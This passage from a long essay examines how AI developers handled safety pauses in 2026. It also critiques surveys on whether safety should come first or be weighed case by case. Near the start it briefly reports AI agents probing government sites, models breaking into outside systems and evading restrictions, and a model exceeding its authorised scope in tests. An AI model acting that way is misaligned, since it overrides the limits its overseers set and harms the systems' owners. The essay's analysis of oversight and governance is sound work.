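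The September pause was more open-ended. The Associated Press (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that OpenAI had stopped training and testing its most capable models and would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. Later that month it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters (September 2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra, so it lost one release but kept the product line.

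In November, Anthropic went on to postpone pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. This was unusual because no accident had prompted it. The company wants to use the time to protect the model's weights (the values that make up the model) from theft and to improve its alignment. It will wait longer if it judges the work insufficient in January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Dario Amodei presents such measures as experiments and makes no permanent commitment to them.

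| Step | Reason | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic adds weapons safeguards, May 2025 | It couldn't tell whether its models had passed a threshold | A rule adopted in advance |
| OpenAI stops Astra work without stronger controls, August 2026 | It couldn't rule out the Critical level | Mostly a rule adopted in advance |
| Anthropic pauses some training and tests, summer 2026 | Its models had broken into outside systems | Judgement after an incident |
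| OpenAI pauses its most capable models, September 2026 | Its agents had evaded restrictions | Judgement after an incident |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The model exceeded its authority in tests | Judgement of test results |
| Anthropic delays its next model, November 2026 | Time for security and alignment | Judgement without an incident |

Competition didn't make restraint impossible, and people who prefer case-by-case decisions can fairly point out that four of the six steps needed no rule and that the company that had dropped its pledge was among those that paused.

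But none of these pauses severely tested the companies' commitments. The ones whose length is known lasted weeks. Two followed break-ins that had already embarrassed the companies, when carrying on might have hurt them more than stopping. The two leading developers were also slowing down at about the same time, which made the competitive disadvantage smaller for each. No company is yet known to have fallen far behind its rivals because it judged its own model too dangerous.

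Judgement is also harder to check than a rule. Anthropic had made a commitment in writing, so Mowshowitz could show that the company had withdrawn it. Outsiders can't tell whether the company restarted reinforcement learning too early, because it had published no condition for restarting.

### Binding everyone at once

If each developer is cautious only while it expects others to be, a binding rule should cover all of them. Amodei's September essay sets out three steps toward such a rule. In the first, outside evaluators work inside each company with the access of an employee and check whether it follows its own safety practices. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for other companies. The second is a set of common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and the third is an agreement with other governments, including China's. In the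 payoff table, the evaluators would make each company more confident that its rivals are being careful, and the common limits could penalise racing.

Amodei acknowledged in the essay that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. The likely obstacle is competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Neither Amodei nor the AI company employees who signed an open letter in July were asking for a halt. According to Fortune (2026), the employees wanted the option of slowing down later.

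The companies replied quickly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace frontier AI development and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, as Romero reports. Altman and Musk had agreed to the least demanding part of the plan. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither endorsed all of it.

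Governments were less receptive. President Trump refused to slow American development, and the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* described the plan as an attempt to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies". In Roussel and colleagues' terms, both governments seemed more afraid of losing the race than of losing control of the technology. They did agree on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. On 29 September Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and the Associated Press (September 2026) headlined its report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

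By the end of November both leading developers were asking for more than that. OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, with the first limit depending on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company wants to track progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. A shared number would avoid some of the vagueness that made Anthropic's thresholds fail, though better text prediction doesn't necessarily make a model proportionally more dangerous.

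OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control by building it. Read literally, that puts avoiding one harm ahead of every other goal. But the limits could move as safeguards improve, and someone would have to decide when to move them.

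In his second essay, published the same day, Amodei called for a law that would apply only to frontier developers. They would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, admit embedded evaluators, and accept government-approved tests. An authority could block training or release. Models with much greater abilities could not help build their successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work.

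Anthropic's own 14-day trial is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one Amodei would like the law to impose on everyone. The gap roughly measures how much competition limits what one company will do alone, though some of it may have other causes, since a short trial is a reasonable way to start.

Amodei has a more hopeful view of competition, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In the November essay he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators fits this account. Mowshowitz replies in his review of the essay that Anthropic also speeds up the field by staying at the front, and that the safety standard it offers as the "top" is woefully inadequate. He adds that the companies that pledged to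 admit evaluators are not giving them the full access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a stricter law and have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. That promise again leaves the decision to the company, at the moment when it would lose the most by stopping.

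### Whether such rules protect the leaders

Critics suspect that companies ask for rules to keep competitors out. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argues that regulation for developers who can afford large legal teams lets established companies write the rules and then shut others out. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a partisan article hostile to Amodei's plan, reports this argument and Le Pogam's complaint that Amodei spends no time on who would control the regulators.

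Regulation does favour large companies. If compliance costs are $20 million a year, they take 0.1% of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion and 4% at one that earns $500 million. Amodei usually answers that the law should exempt small developers. Laws in California and New York already apply some requirements only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, but Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether this spares them the burden. A growing company would also face the full requirements just as it became a serious competitor.

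Several details of the plan count against the charge. A waiting period sets back the company with the best model most, because that company has the most to gain from using the model to build the next one. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and says that obeying the regulations shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. A company that only wanted shelter from competition would have good reason to ask for the opposite on both points. Amodei's company may still have mixed motives, and a rule that protects incumbents can also prevent a disaster. Legislators can deal with the two effects separately, for instance by using public funds to pay for small developers' audits.

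### Who can stop the company

Voluntary restraint has worked before. In the 1970s biologists postponed certain experiments with recombinant DNA until they had agreed on precautions at the Asilomar conference of 1975. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites this example but warns that commercial rivals rarely hold back the way scientific rivals may. It gives the case of the 737 Max, where pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the aircraft's limitations.

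The 737 Max had software that could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Aviation had strict rules, but Boeing understated how dangerous the software was, and the US Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the certification to Boeing's own employees. After the first crash, the agency weighed the case itself. Its analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, and it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. The case doesn't show that either fixed rules or judgement is useless.

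Regulators around the world finally grounded the aircraft, and they could do so without Boeing's agreement. No AI company has faced an equivalent order to stop training. Developers started the 2026 pauses voluntarily and could end them whenever they chose.

The record therefore supports less than either side usually claims. Rules that a company sets for itself change what it does when they require little sacrifice, but they are weakest when they require a lot, which is when people most want them to hold. Case-by-case judgement has led companies to pause, though mostly after something had gone wrong. Someone who wants safety to come first has more reason to ask for a rule that binds every leading developer and that an outsider can enforce than to collect promises from individual companies. Someone who trusts judgement can ask a company to publish, when it begins a pause, the conditions for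 resuming, so that outsiders can tell whether it finished the safety work before it resumed.

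## The survey that asked the question directly

The people who build and use AI agents may want something different from what companies do under competition. Larger surveys have asked AI researchers about safety and speed, but Nikola Balic's 2025 survey of 130 people offered safety first and case-by-case evaluation as rival answers to one question. Case-by-case evaluation got 30% and safety first got 28%, but the survey is too weak to show either that practitioners narrowly prefer judging each case or that they are evenly divided.

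### Who answered

Balic wrote ten fixed-choice questions about AI agents and tested them on seven experts. Anonymous volunteers then answered online in April and May 2025. Most recruiting took place through an event on coding with AI, run by the technology publisher O'Reilly, and the event's chat server.

O'Reilly subtitled the event "The End of Software Development as We Know It", and Balic acknowledges that the sample probably contains too many people with a special interest in AI. The survey recorded nothing about respondents except their region, which Balic worked out from their time zones, so nobody knows how many built AI systems for a living, how many only used them, or whether any worked on safety. Most were in the Americas or Europe. Only 23% reported that their organisations were already deploying agents. They answered more than a year before the break-ins of summer 2026, which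 may have changed some minds.

The survey's website had a public page that showed the results as they came in, with a summary written by a language model. Anyone who looked at that page before answering knew which answers were popular.

### Question 9 and the questions around it

Question 9 was "How should society approach the ethical trade-offs with autonomous agents?" The questionnaire printed with the results lists four answers.

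| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Prioritize innovation even with some safety risks | Not stated in the text |
| Prioritize safety even at the cost of innovation | 28% |
| Case-by-case evaluation with expert oversight | 30% |
| No opinion | Not stated in the text |

The two answers without a stated share must account for the remaining 42%. Balic describes case-by-case evaluation and safety first as the preferred answers, so the other two presumably drew between 14% and 28% each. That would mean between 18 and 36 people wanted to put innovation first.

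Balic also asked how people and agents should work together, and 73% answered that humans should have final decision-making authority. Asked whether they would sacrifice control for efficiency, 38% said they would give up some control for significant gains and 32% said they would never give up any. At least 14 people must therefore have wanted humans to have final authority and also been willing to give up some control. These views are consistent if, for example, an agent may reorder printer paper but not sign contracts.

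The 32% who chose to keep control "regardless of efficiency" come closer to holding a protected value than the people who chose safety first in question 9, because safety "even at the cost of innovation" could mean lexical priority or only a heavy weight on harm.

### Thirty-nine people against thirty-six

Of the 130 people, 39 (30%) chose one answer and about 36 (28%) chose the other. If those 75 people had each chosen between the two by tossing a coin, the split would have been at least this uneven about four times in five.

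Pollsters usually express this kind of uncertainty as a margin of error. For a simple random sample of n people, the 95% margin on a share p is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

This gives about 8 percentage points for each answer. Le, Diop and Al-Emadi (2013), in *Practical Guidance on Calculating Sampling Error in Election Polls*, point out that this margin doesn't apply to the gap between two answers from the same sample, because a person who picks one answer can't pick the other. The margin on the gap is:

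1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) ÷ n)

For shares of 30% and 28%, the margin of error on the gap is about 13 points. The 2-point lead is therefore compatible with a true lead of 15 points for case-by-case evaluation or 11 points for safety first. A survey would need more than 5,500 respondents before a 2-point gap exceeded its margin. The same formula gives a margin of about 14 points on the gap between the 38% who would trade some control and the 32% who never would, so that 6-point gap is also within the margin.

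These margins assume a random sample, but Balic's respondents were self-selected. Under the American Association for Public Opinion Research's current *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), researchers may give a measure of precision for such a sample only if they describe and validate the statistical model behind it. Langer (2026), in slides for the association's May conference, quotes its warning that a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample is "misleading". The margins of 8 and 13 points therefore show only that even a random sample of this size couldn't have shown a reliable difference between the two answers. They leave out any bias from who came to the event, which nobody can calculate.

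### One answer with something extra

Only the case-by-case answer includes expert oversight. Someone who wanted a fixed safety rule with experts to enforce it had to choose between the rule and the experts. Someone who wanted each company to judge its own projects, without outside experts, had no suitable answer. Some of the 39 may have voted mainly for expert oversight. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, review experiments in which responses often changed a great deal once a question spelled out an alternative. They note that in some of these experiments, the new wording arguably introduced a new issue.

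The answers also differ in whether they include a downside. The one that puts innovation first includes "some safety risks" and the one that puts safety first includes "the cost of innovation", but the case-by-case answer includes none.

The word "society" also makes the answers harder to interpret. An engineer may want a regulator to examine every agent separately but want a fixed rule at work, because she doesn't trust her own managers to weigh the risks when a launch is late. Question 9 records only her first opinion. It also has no option for people who would set a limit on risk and weigh benefits only when the risk is below it, as Britain's workplace regulator does. They could reasonably have chosen either safety first or case-by-case evaluation.

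Balic did well to include "No opinion". Kalton and Schuman describe an experiment in which about 30% of respondents gave opinions on proposed laws that hardly anyone had heard of. Offering an explicit "no opinion" answer cut this to 10% or less. Some researchers object that such an answer lets people avoid the effort of thinking. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested the option on 4,810 Americans, half of whom could answer "don't know" to eight policy questions. It shifted the balance of opinion on only some issues, generally by one to three points, and people who could say "don't know" were more confident in the answers they gave. The option matters most on unfamiliar issues, so it is probably more useful for a question about the ethics of AI agents than for one about abortion.

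### The pull of the middle

Case-by-case evaluation also looks like a compromise between the other two answers, and people tend to choose compromises. Psychologists call this the compromise effect. Simonson and Tversky demonstrated it with cameras in *Choice in Context* (1992). When 106 people chose between a $169.99 camera and a $239.99 one, they split evenly. When another 115 people could also choose a $469.99 model, 22% chose the cheapest camera, 57% the middle one and 21% the most expensive. Among those who chose one of the two cheaper cameras, the share choosing the $239.99 one rose from 50% to 72%, although neither camera had changed.

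Simonson and Tversky explain this by supposing that people compare the options with one another and give more weight to drawbacks than to matching advantages. An extreme option has a large drawback compared with the opposite extreme, while the middle one has only small drawbacks compared with either. An option is the middle one if it lies between the others in quality or price, wherever it appears on the page. Case-by-case evaluation is the last of the three opinions on the printed questionnaire, but it lies between the other two in how much safety and innovation it appears to give up.

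The compromise effect could distort what the survey reveals about people's attitudes to risk. Beauchamp, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) studied this bias in an experiment with 550 people, reported in *Measuring and controlling for the compromise effect when estimating risk preference parameters*. They treat it as a practical problem for economists who infer such attitudes from choices.

Opinion surveys have a similar problem with neutral answers. Kalton and Schuman report that explicitly offering a neutral answer raised its share by 10 to 20 points in one series of experiments and by 15 to 49 in another. If 12 of Balic's 39 chose case-by-case evaluation only because it seemed moderate, and half of those 12 would otherwise have chosen safety first, then safety first would have led by 42 to 27.

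The numbers in that example are invented, and case-by-case evaluation, the middle answer, might not have gained support at the expense of safety. When Simonson and Tversky offered options that differed in quality and price, the middle one often took customers mainly from the cheap, low-quality end. They speculate that buyers see quality as the purpose of a purchase and price as only a means. If Balic's respondents thought of safety as buyers think of quality, the middle answer would have taken support mostly from innovation first. Simonson and Tversky's evidence also comes from students choosing consumer goods, and people may hold moral views more firmly than preferences between cameras.

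A split-ballot experiment, in which comparable groups answer different versions of a question, could settle this. One half might see the four printed answers, and the other half a version that drops the case-by-case answer or attaches expert oversight to all three opinions. With only 65 people in each half, though, an answer chosen by about 30% would have to gain or lose roughly 16 points before the difference exceeded its margin of error.

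### Answers missing from the questionnaire

The most serious problem is in Balic's analysis, which sorts respondents into groups with similar answers and describes each group by its most common answer to every question. The groups have 55, 14 and 57 people, which add up to 126 rather than 130. The regional counts also add up to 126, so the same four people may be missing from both. The discrepancy matters little for question 9, since 30% and 28% of 126 are 38 and 35 people.

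In the table of groups, the most common answer to question 9 in both large groups is "Open source transparency", which isn't among the four printed answers. Other questions have the same problem. For example, "Job security (including your own position)" appears as an answer to whether respondents would sacrifice control for efficiency, but it would suit a question about what they would sacrifice. The most likely explanation is that the table comes from a different version of the questionnaire, though Balic doesn't mention one.

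The table can't describe the same answers as the headline results. In the two large groups, the most common view on how people and agents should work together was a "fluid/dynamic number" of agents, and in the small group it was "No opinion". Since final human authority wasn't the most common answer in any group, at most half of each group can have chosen it, or 27, 28 and 7 people. Even if all four missing respondents chose it too, the total would be 66 people, or 51% of the sample. The headline figure is 73%, or 95 people.

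The written descriptions of the groups don't match the table either. The text describes the group of 57 as the one already deploying agents, while the table gives that answer to the group of 55. Swapping the two labels removes most of the differences, but not the one on question 9, where the text describes one large group as preferring "market competition and user choice". That answer appears neither in the table nor among the printed options.

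These contradictions leave no basis for Balic's three types of respondent, or for the claim that all three wanted human oversight. They cast less doubt on the 30% and 28% shares, which Balic reports in the words of the printed answers. Still, if respondents saw a longer list, the 42% who chose neither answer may include people who wanted open-source code or market competition, and the estimate for innovation first would be too high. AAPOR requires researchers to disclose the exact wording of questions and answers for this reason. Balic has published the data and analysis scripts, so a recount could show which version people answered.

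### Trust, ethics and "No opinion"

Balic also tested all 45 pairs of questions for links between the answers. One of the strongest links was between question 9 and a question about whether developers describe their agents honestly. Balic doesn't state in the text which answers went together, so readers can't tell from it whether people who distrust developers are more likely to want safety first.

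The link between views on trust and ethics may come largely from people who had no opinion on either. This is an inference from the group of 14 whose most common answer to most questions was "No opinion". If those 14 gave that answer to both questions, nobody else did, and the other 116 people's views on trust and ethics were unrelated, Cramér's V would be about 0.58. Balic used this measure, which runs from 0 for no link to 1 for a perfect one, and counts anything from 0.5 as large. If only 10 people answered "No opinion" to both questions, and another 4 gave that answer to just one, the figure would still be at least 0.47, above the 0.3 that Balic used to pick out the strongest links.

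Recalculating without the "No opinion" answers would show whether any link remains. The clusters are too unreliable to confirm that the 14 answered this way. The significance tests are also unreliable because so few people gave some combinations of answers. Balic planned to use an exact test for small numbers only when both questions had two possible answers, but every printed question has at least four.

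Only one question in the survey is about conduct, namely whether the respondent's organisation is already deploying agents. Balic tried to predict the answer from respondents' attitudes, but none of them was a significant predictor. However, only about 30 people reported deploying agents, and the printed answers to the other nine questions produce 32 predictors, so the test had little chance of finding a real connection. Some respondents who chose safety first may work for companies that release new agents every month, and this survey can't show how many.

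## What other surveys, interviews and letters show

Other researchers have questioned larger or better-defined groups than Balic did, but none asked people to choose between a fixed safety priority and case-by-case evaluation. They asked related questions, such as whether safety research deserves more attention or how fast AI should advance. The same person can favour caution on one of these questions and speed on another, so the wording of each question matters as much as the percentages.

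### More safety research, at no stated price

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, report a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They contacted 3,030 people in autumn 2019, and 524 (17%) replied. Asked "How much should AI safety be prioritized relative to today?", 68% wanted it to have more priority. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report a larger survey from autumn 2023, with 2,778 participants (15% of those contacted). Of the 1,329 who answered a question about how much society should prioritise AI safety research, 70% said more than it does now.

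Both questions are about the direction of change, and neither mentions what would be given up for it. A researcher who wants to raise safety's share of funding from 2% to 3% answers "more", and so does one who wants to stop every project until its developer proves it safe. Someone who wants both more safety research and faster AI development can also answer "more".

The definition of safety research also affects the result. In a 2016 survey that defined it as research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, only 47% of researchers wanted it to have more priority. Zhang and colleagues found 68%, but their definition was broader and included making systems more robust and trustworthy. Much of that is ordinary engineering that customers would pay for, so some of the rise may come from the wording. But Grace and colleagues used almost the same definition as the 2016 survey and still found 70%,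 so opinion probably did change.

People can think a problem is important without putting it first. When Grace and colleagues described the alignment problem to survey respondents, 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field. Most also thought it harder than other problems in AI, but respondents didn't generally consider it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

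Two other results from Zhang and colleagues relate more closely to the choice between rules and individual judgement. In one, 59% agreed that institutions should discuss the possible harms of research before publishing it, which is a form of case-by-case evaluation. In the other, 58% strongly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20% for surveillance tools and 6% for military logistics. 31% said they would resign, or threaten to, if their own organisation took up work on such weapons. Many researchers therefore seem willing to judge most work individually but refuse one kind outright, much as the EU's AI Act bans some practices and manages the risks of others.

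### How fast, and when

Grace and colleagues also asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future.

| Preferred speed | Share |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| The same as now | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

Slightly more people wanted faster progress (38.4%) than slower (34.7%), and about 80% chose one of the three middle answers. This is consistent with 70% wanting more safety research, because the question didn't present slower progress as necessary for safety. Respondents might prefer slower progress because they worry about jobs, or faster progress because they hope for new medicines.

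The question required respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removes the problem of competition. Someone who answered "somewhat slower" may still want their own employer to keep up with its rivals. The survey took place in 2023, three years before AI agents broke into outside companies' systems.

Small changes in a question's wording can change the answers a great deal. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. The two events sound almost identical, but the combined forecasts put a 50% chance on the first by 2047 and on the second by 2116, 69 years later. A difference of a few percentage points between "faster" and "slower" is therefore weak evidence of what researchers prefer.

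Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked when, rather than how fast, people should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists. He contacted 1,090 people and 111 took part, roughly two-thirds of them academic researchers. They could answer never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible. Most of the safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry were more divided.

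"Never" in this question rules out one technology, and someone could choose that answer after weighing the benefits and risks. Someone who always puts safety first could choose "soon" if they thought developers would soon know how to build AGI safely, so the answers depend on forecasts as well as priorities.

Field also asked the experts whether they agreed that "Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time". Only 17% did, and he takes this as strong consensus against the idea that safety work slows progress. But the statement joins two claims, so someone who thinks safety work slows progress but is worth the delay can't answer accurately. The result is good evidence that few of these experts consider safety work a waste of time. It doesn't show how many think it slows progress, though the share is probably at least 17%.

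Other answers in the same survey also show that people can be both cautious and sceptical about catastrophic risks. Among respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about these risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate them. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% must have agreed with both statements.

### Red lines and transparency

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier developers, four used to, and nine were academics. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they didn't agree on a fixed rule for dealing with it. They split over red lines, which the interviewers defined as limits that should trigger a big response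 from developers or governments when crossed.

Even the supporters of red lines saw problems with them. A line set at a test score is easy to check, but the score may have little to do with the danger. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger better, but nobody knows exactly what would count as crossing that line. Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance without intrusive surveillance. One researcher at a frontier developer thought that AI might cross a threshold without much happening, in which case a ban would have blocked progress for nothing. A former employee of such a company described a red line as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

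According to the paper's summary, almost all the researchers favoured transparency measures, such as requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research. In the detailed results, only five clearly preferred transparency to rigid thresholds, often without being asked about it directly. Both statements can be true, because a person may want compulsory reporting as well as red lines. The interviews show that few of these researchers oppose transparency, but not that most would choose it over a limit.

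A reporting duty is also a fixed rule, since a company would have to report even when its managers thought secrecy more beneficial. But it leaves open what outsiders should do with the information. That may explain why it appeals to people who otherwise disagree, because they need the information whether they want to enforce strict limits or judge each case.

Percentages from this sample would be unreliable. The interviewers invited 182 people and found ten of their 25 participants through professional contacts and recommendations. One researcher developed the categories alone, and an AI model sorted the participants' positions for the charts.

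### How people reason about a dilemma

Roberts and Zarrin interviewed 11 people who work with AI agents and so fit this question better than conference authors do. Each discussed three invented dilemmas about a sales agent, a scheduling agent and a purchasing agent. The interviewers expected them to appeal to values such as fairness and safety, but most seldom did. Roberts and Zarrin instead found three ways of reasoning.

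Customer-centred reasoners asked what the law allows and what the client wants. One software engineer asked whether OneNote would be to blame if he used it to plan a robbery. Design-centred reasoners looked for technical safeguards, such as having a person make the final decision. Ethics-centred reasoners thought a company should sometimes do more than the law requires, and one product manager said, "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong".

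None of the dilemmas set safety against speed. In the closest one, an agent assigned more and more work to the same employees, and a fairer algorithm would have made scheduling less efficient. Still, the three ways of reasoning suggest why practitioners might mean different things by "safety first". A customer-centred seller may mean that the product complies with the law, a design-centred engineer may mean that it has the right controls, and an ethics-centred designer may mean that it shouldn't exist if it harms people. So all three could choose the same answer in a survey and still disagree about the next release.

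Roberts and Zarrin noticed that people in technical jobs leaned towards design-centred reasoning, but a larger study gives some reason not to infer opinions from job titles. Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025), in *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, surveyed 414 people in AI roles in 43 countries and found that familiarity with ethics principles varied more within roles than between them. The survey measured familiarity rather than how much delay people would accept to follow the principles, so it is only limited evidence of their views on safety and speed.

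### What developers do with a deadline

The most useful evidence comes from people describing decisions they had already made. In *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026), 35 IBM developers from different product teams explained how they handle the risks of the agents they build. All had worked on reducing such risks. Each ranked five risks relevant to their own product and gave reasons for the order.

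Most of their reasons concerned the success of the product. Fourteen prioritized risks that would make the agent do its task badly, 13 risks that would put users off, and 11 breaches of regulations. Nine considered whether a risk mattered to clients or current business goals. One developer postponed work on the risk that an agent might exploit users' trust because it belonged much later in the product's schedule.

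When Lee and colleagues asked what held safety work back, 22 developers mentioned the extra engineering, 12 mentioned a loss of performance and 10 mentioned competition with business priorities. Nine said they put off safeguards because of time pressure. Fifteen described risks they regarded as partly someone else's responsibility, often because another team had built the component.

In practice, many of these developers judge risks case by case, but without the expert oversight that Balic's respondents could vote for. They give most weight to harms that would hurt the company, and less to harms to people outside it unless a regulator or client speaks up for them.

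Yet the same developers use fixed rules inside their products. One team made sure that its agent would never combine a confidential sales database with Google Search. Another developer treated an accuracy below 80% as a sign that the agent was harming the system it was supposed to help. Such a rule is easy to follow, because a programmer writes it once and the software applies it however late the project is running. Developers find it harder to keep a rule that delays the whole product, because managers with a launch date must decide each time whether to follow it.

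These accounts come from one large company with its own AI ethics board, and a small start-up may behave quite differently. The three people who coded most of the interviews worked at the company, although outside colleagues helped to develop the categories.

### Executives and the public

In a 2026 poll by the accounting and consulting firm EY, 85% of 500 technology executives put speed to market above exhaustive vetting. This is the strongest result for speed in any of these studies, but the word "exhaustive" makes it weaker than it looks. An executive who thinks two months of testing are enough and twelve are excessive would choose speed, and so might an engineer who believes in fixed safety limits. EY paid for the poll and sells companies advice on managing AI. Its business benefits from a gap between how fast firms release AI and how well they check it, which may have influenced the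 choice of question.

The public gave almost the opposite answer to a different question. In 2025 the polling company Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit organisation that promotes American competitiveness in AI, asked American adults which of two policies they preferred. Eighty per cent chose keeping government rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, and 9% chose developing AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer such rules.

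Gallup's question is better than most because it states a drawback of each policy. But it offers only two extremes, with no option to judge each system separately. It also doesn't specify how much slower development would be, so people who would accept a delay of a month are counted with people who would accept twenty years. The phrase "data security" may also have attracted people who care about their bank details and have no opinion about dangerous AI.

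The two results can't show that executives and the public disagree by 70 points, because a person can consistently want a law that requires certain tests and want companies to release a product as soon as it passes them. But the public's view is a poor guide to what practitioners think. Roberts and Zarrin describe an earlier survey, by Jakesch and colleagues, in which the American public emphasised safety, privacy and performance, while AI practitioners were more likely to emphasise fairness, inclusiveness and dignity. The practitioners also tended to rate such values less important overall.

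### What a signature shows

Open letters also show stated preferences, but only those of people who chose to sign. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier" when it appeared in July 2026. They asked for an option to slow down later, which is weaker than demanding a slowdown now and much weaker than demanding a rule that safety always comes first.

A letter gives people no way to sign in disagreement or partial agreement. The number of signatures also means little without knowing how many people could have signed. If 20,000 employees saw the letter, 1,100 signatures would represent 5.5% of them. The other 94.5% would include opponents, people who feared for their jobs, and people who never got round to signing.

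Such letters are often worded broadly enough for people with different priorities to sign them. In 2023 many leading AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that called for worldwide efforts to keep AI from wiping out humanity, and ranked this danger with others, such as pandemics, that threaten whole societies. This wording makes it one priority among several, so a person who accepts no risk of extinction and a person who weighs that risk against the benefits of AI could both sign.

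Signatures are in one way better evidence than survey answers, because people who criticise an employer in public may suffer for it. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, the company's work for the US Department of Defense, and Google later decided not to renew the contract. The petition concerned a specific project that Google could drop, so people could see afterwards whether the petition had worked. It is harder to tell whether a request for an option to slow down later has worked, because a company can agree to it without changing anything now.

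### When "never" gives way

Some respondents in these studies chose absolute answers, as did the 32% of Balic's respondents who would never give up control for efficiency. In *Protected Values* (1997), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca tested how firmly people hold such views by asking them about trade-offs such as destroying natural forest for economic gain. People who refused to trade at all also tended to say that the amount of destruction made no difference, to feel angry at the thought of a trade, and to deny that anyone had to make one.

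The denial matters for AI because a developer who thinks that safety work never delays anything can sincerely promise to put safety first without expecting to give anything up. Some of the people who rejected Field's statement about safety work may have held this view. Their "always" would then be a prediction about how projects go, and they might abandon it the first time a safeguard prevented a launch.

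In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Baron and Sarah Leshner found that people would often trade a value they had called protected when the chance or amount of harm was small enough compared with the benefit. Some people also withdrew the claim that a value was absolute when asked to think of counterexamples. Many people who say "never" seem to have ordinary cases in mind, not a one-in-a-million risk.

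People also have a social reason to say that safety comes first. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Philip Tetlock and colleagues described a hospital director who had to decide whether to spend a million dollars to save a boy's life. Participants thought worse of a director who deliberated for a long time, even if he saved the boy, because weighing a life against money offended them. When the choice was between two boys, they thought better of a director who took his time.

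In a survey, the word "innovation" suggests money, so choosing it over safety resembles the first choice the director faced. If the question instead mentioned patients waiting for a treatment, it would resemble the second, and some people who had refused any trade-off might start weighing safety against speed. A manager who tells the public that she weighed a month's revenue against a small risk of deaths can expect outrage, so she has good reason to say that safety always comes first, however she makes her decisions.

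Some people who answer "never" may be sincere and keep to a strict rule even after seeing the counterexamples. Asking the question once in a questionnaire, in general terms, can't identify them.

### Answers that change within two weeks

People may also answer the same moral question differently on different days. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants which of two patients should receive a single available kidney. The patients differed in details such as how many years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. Participants made 60 such choices in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices were the same in every session, except for the order of the patients and their details.

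Participants almost never changed their answer when nearly everybody agreed about a pair of patients. On the controversial pairs, they went against their usual choice about 10% to 18% of the time. In the larger of the two studies, only 5 of 52 people answered every repeated question consistently.

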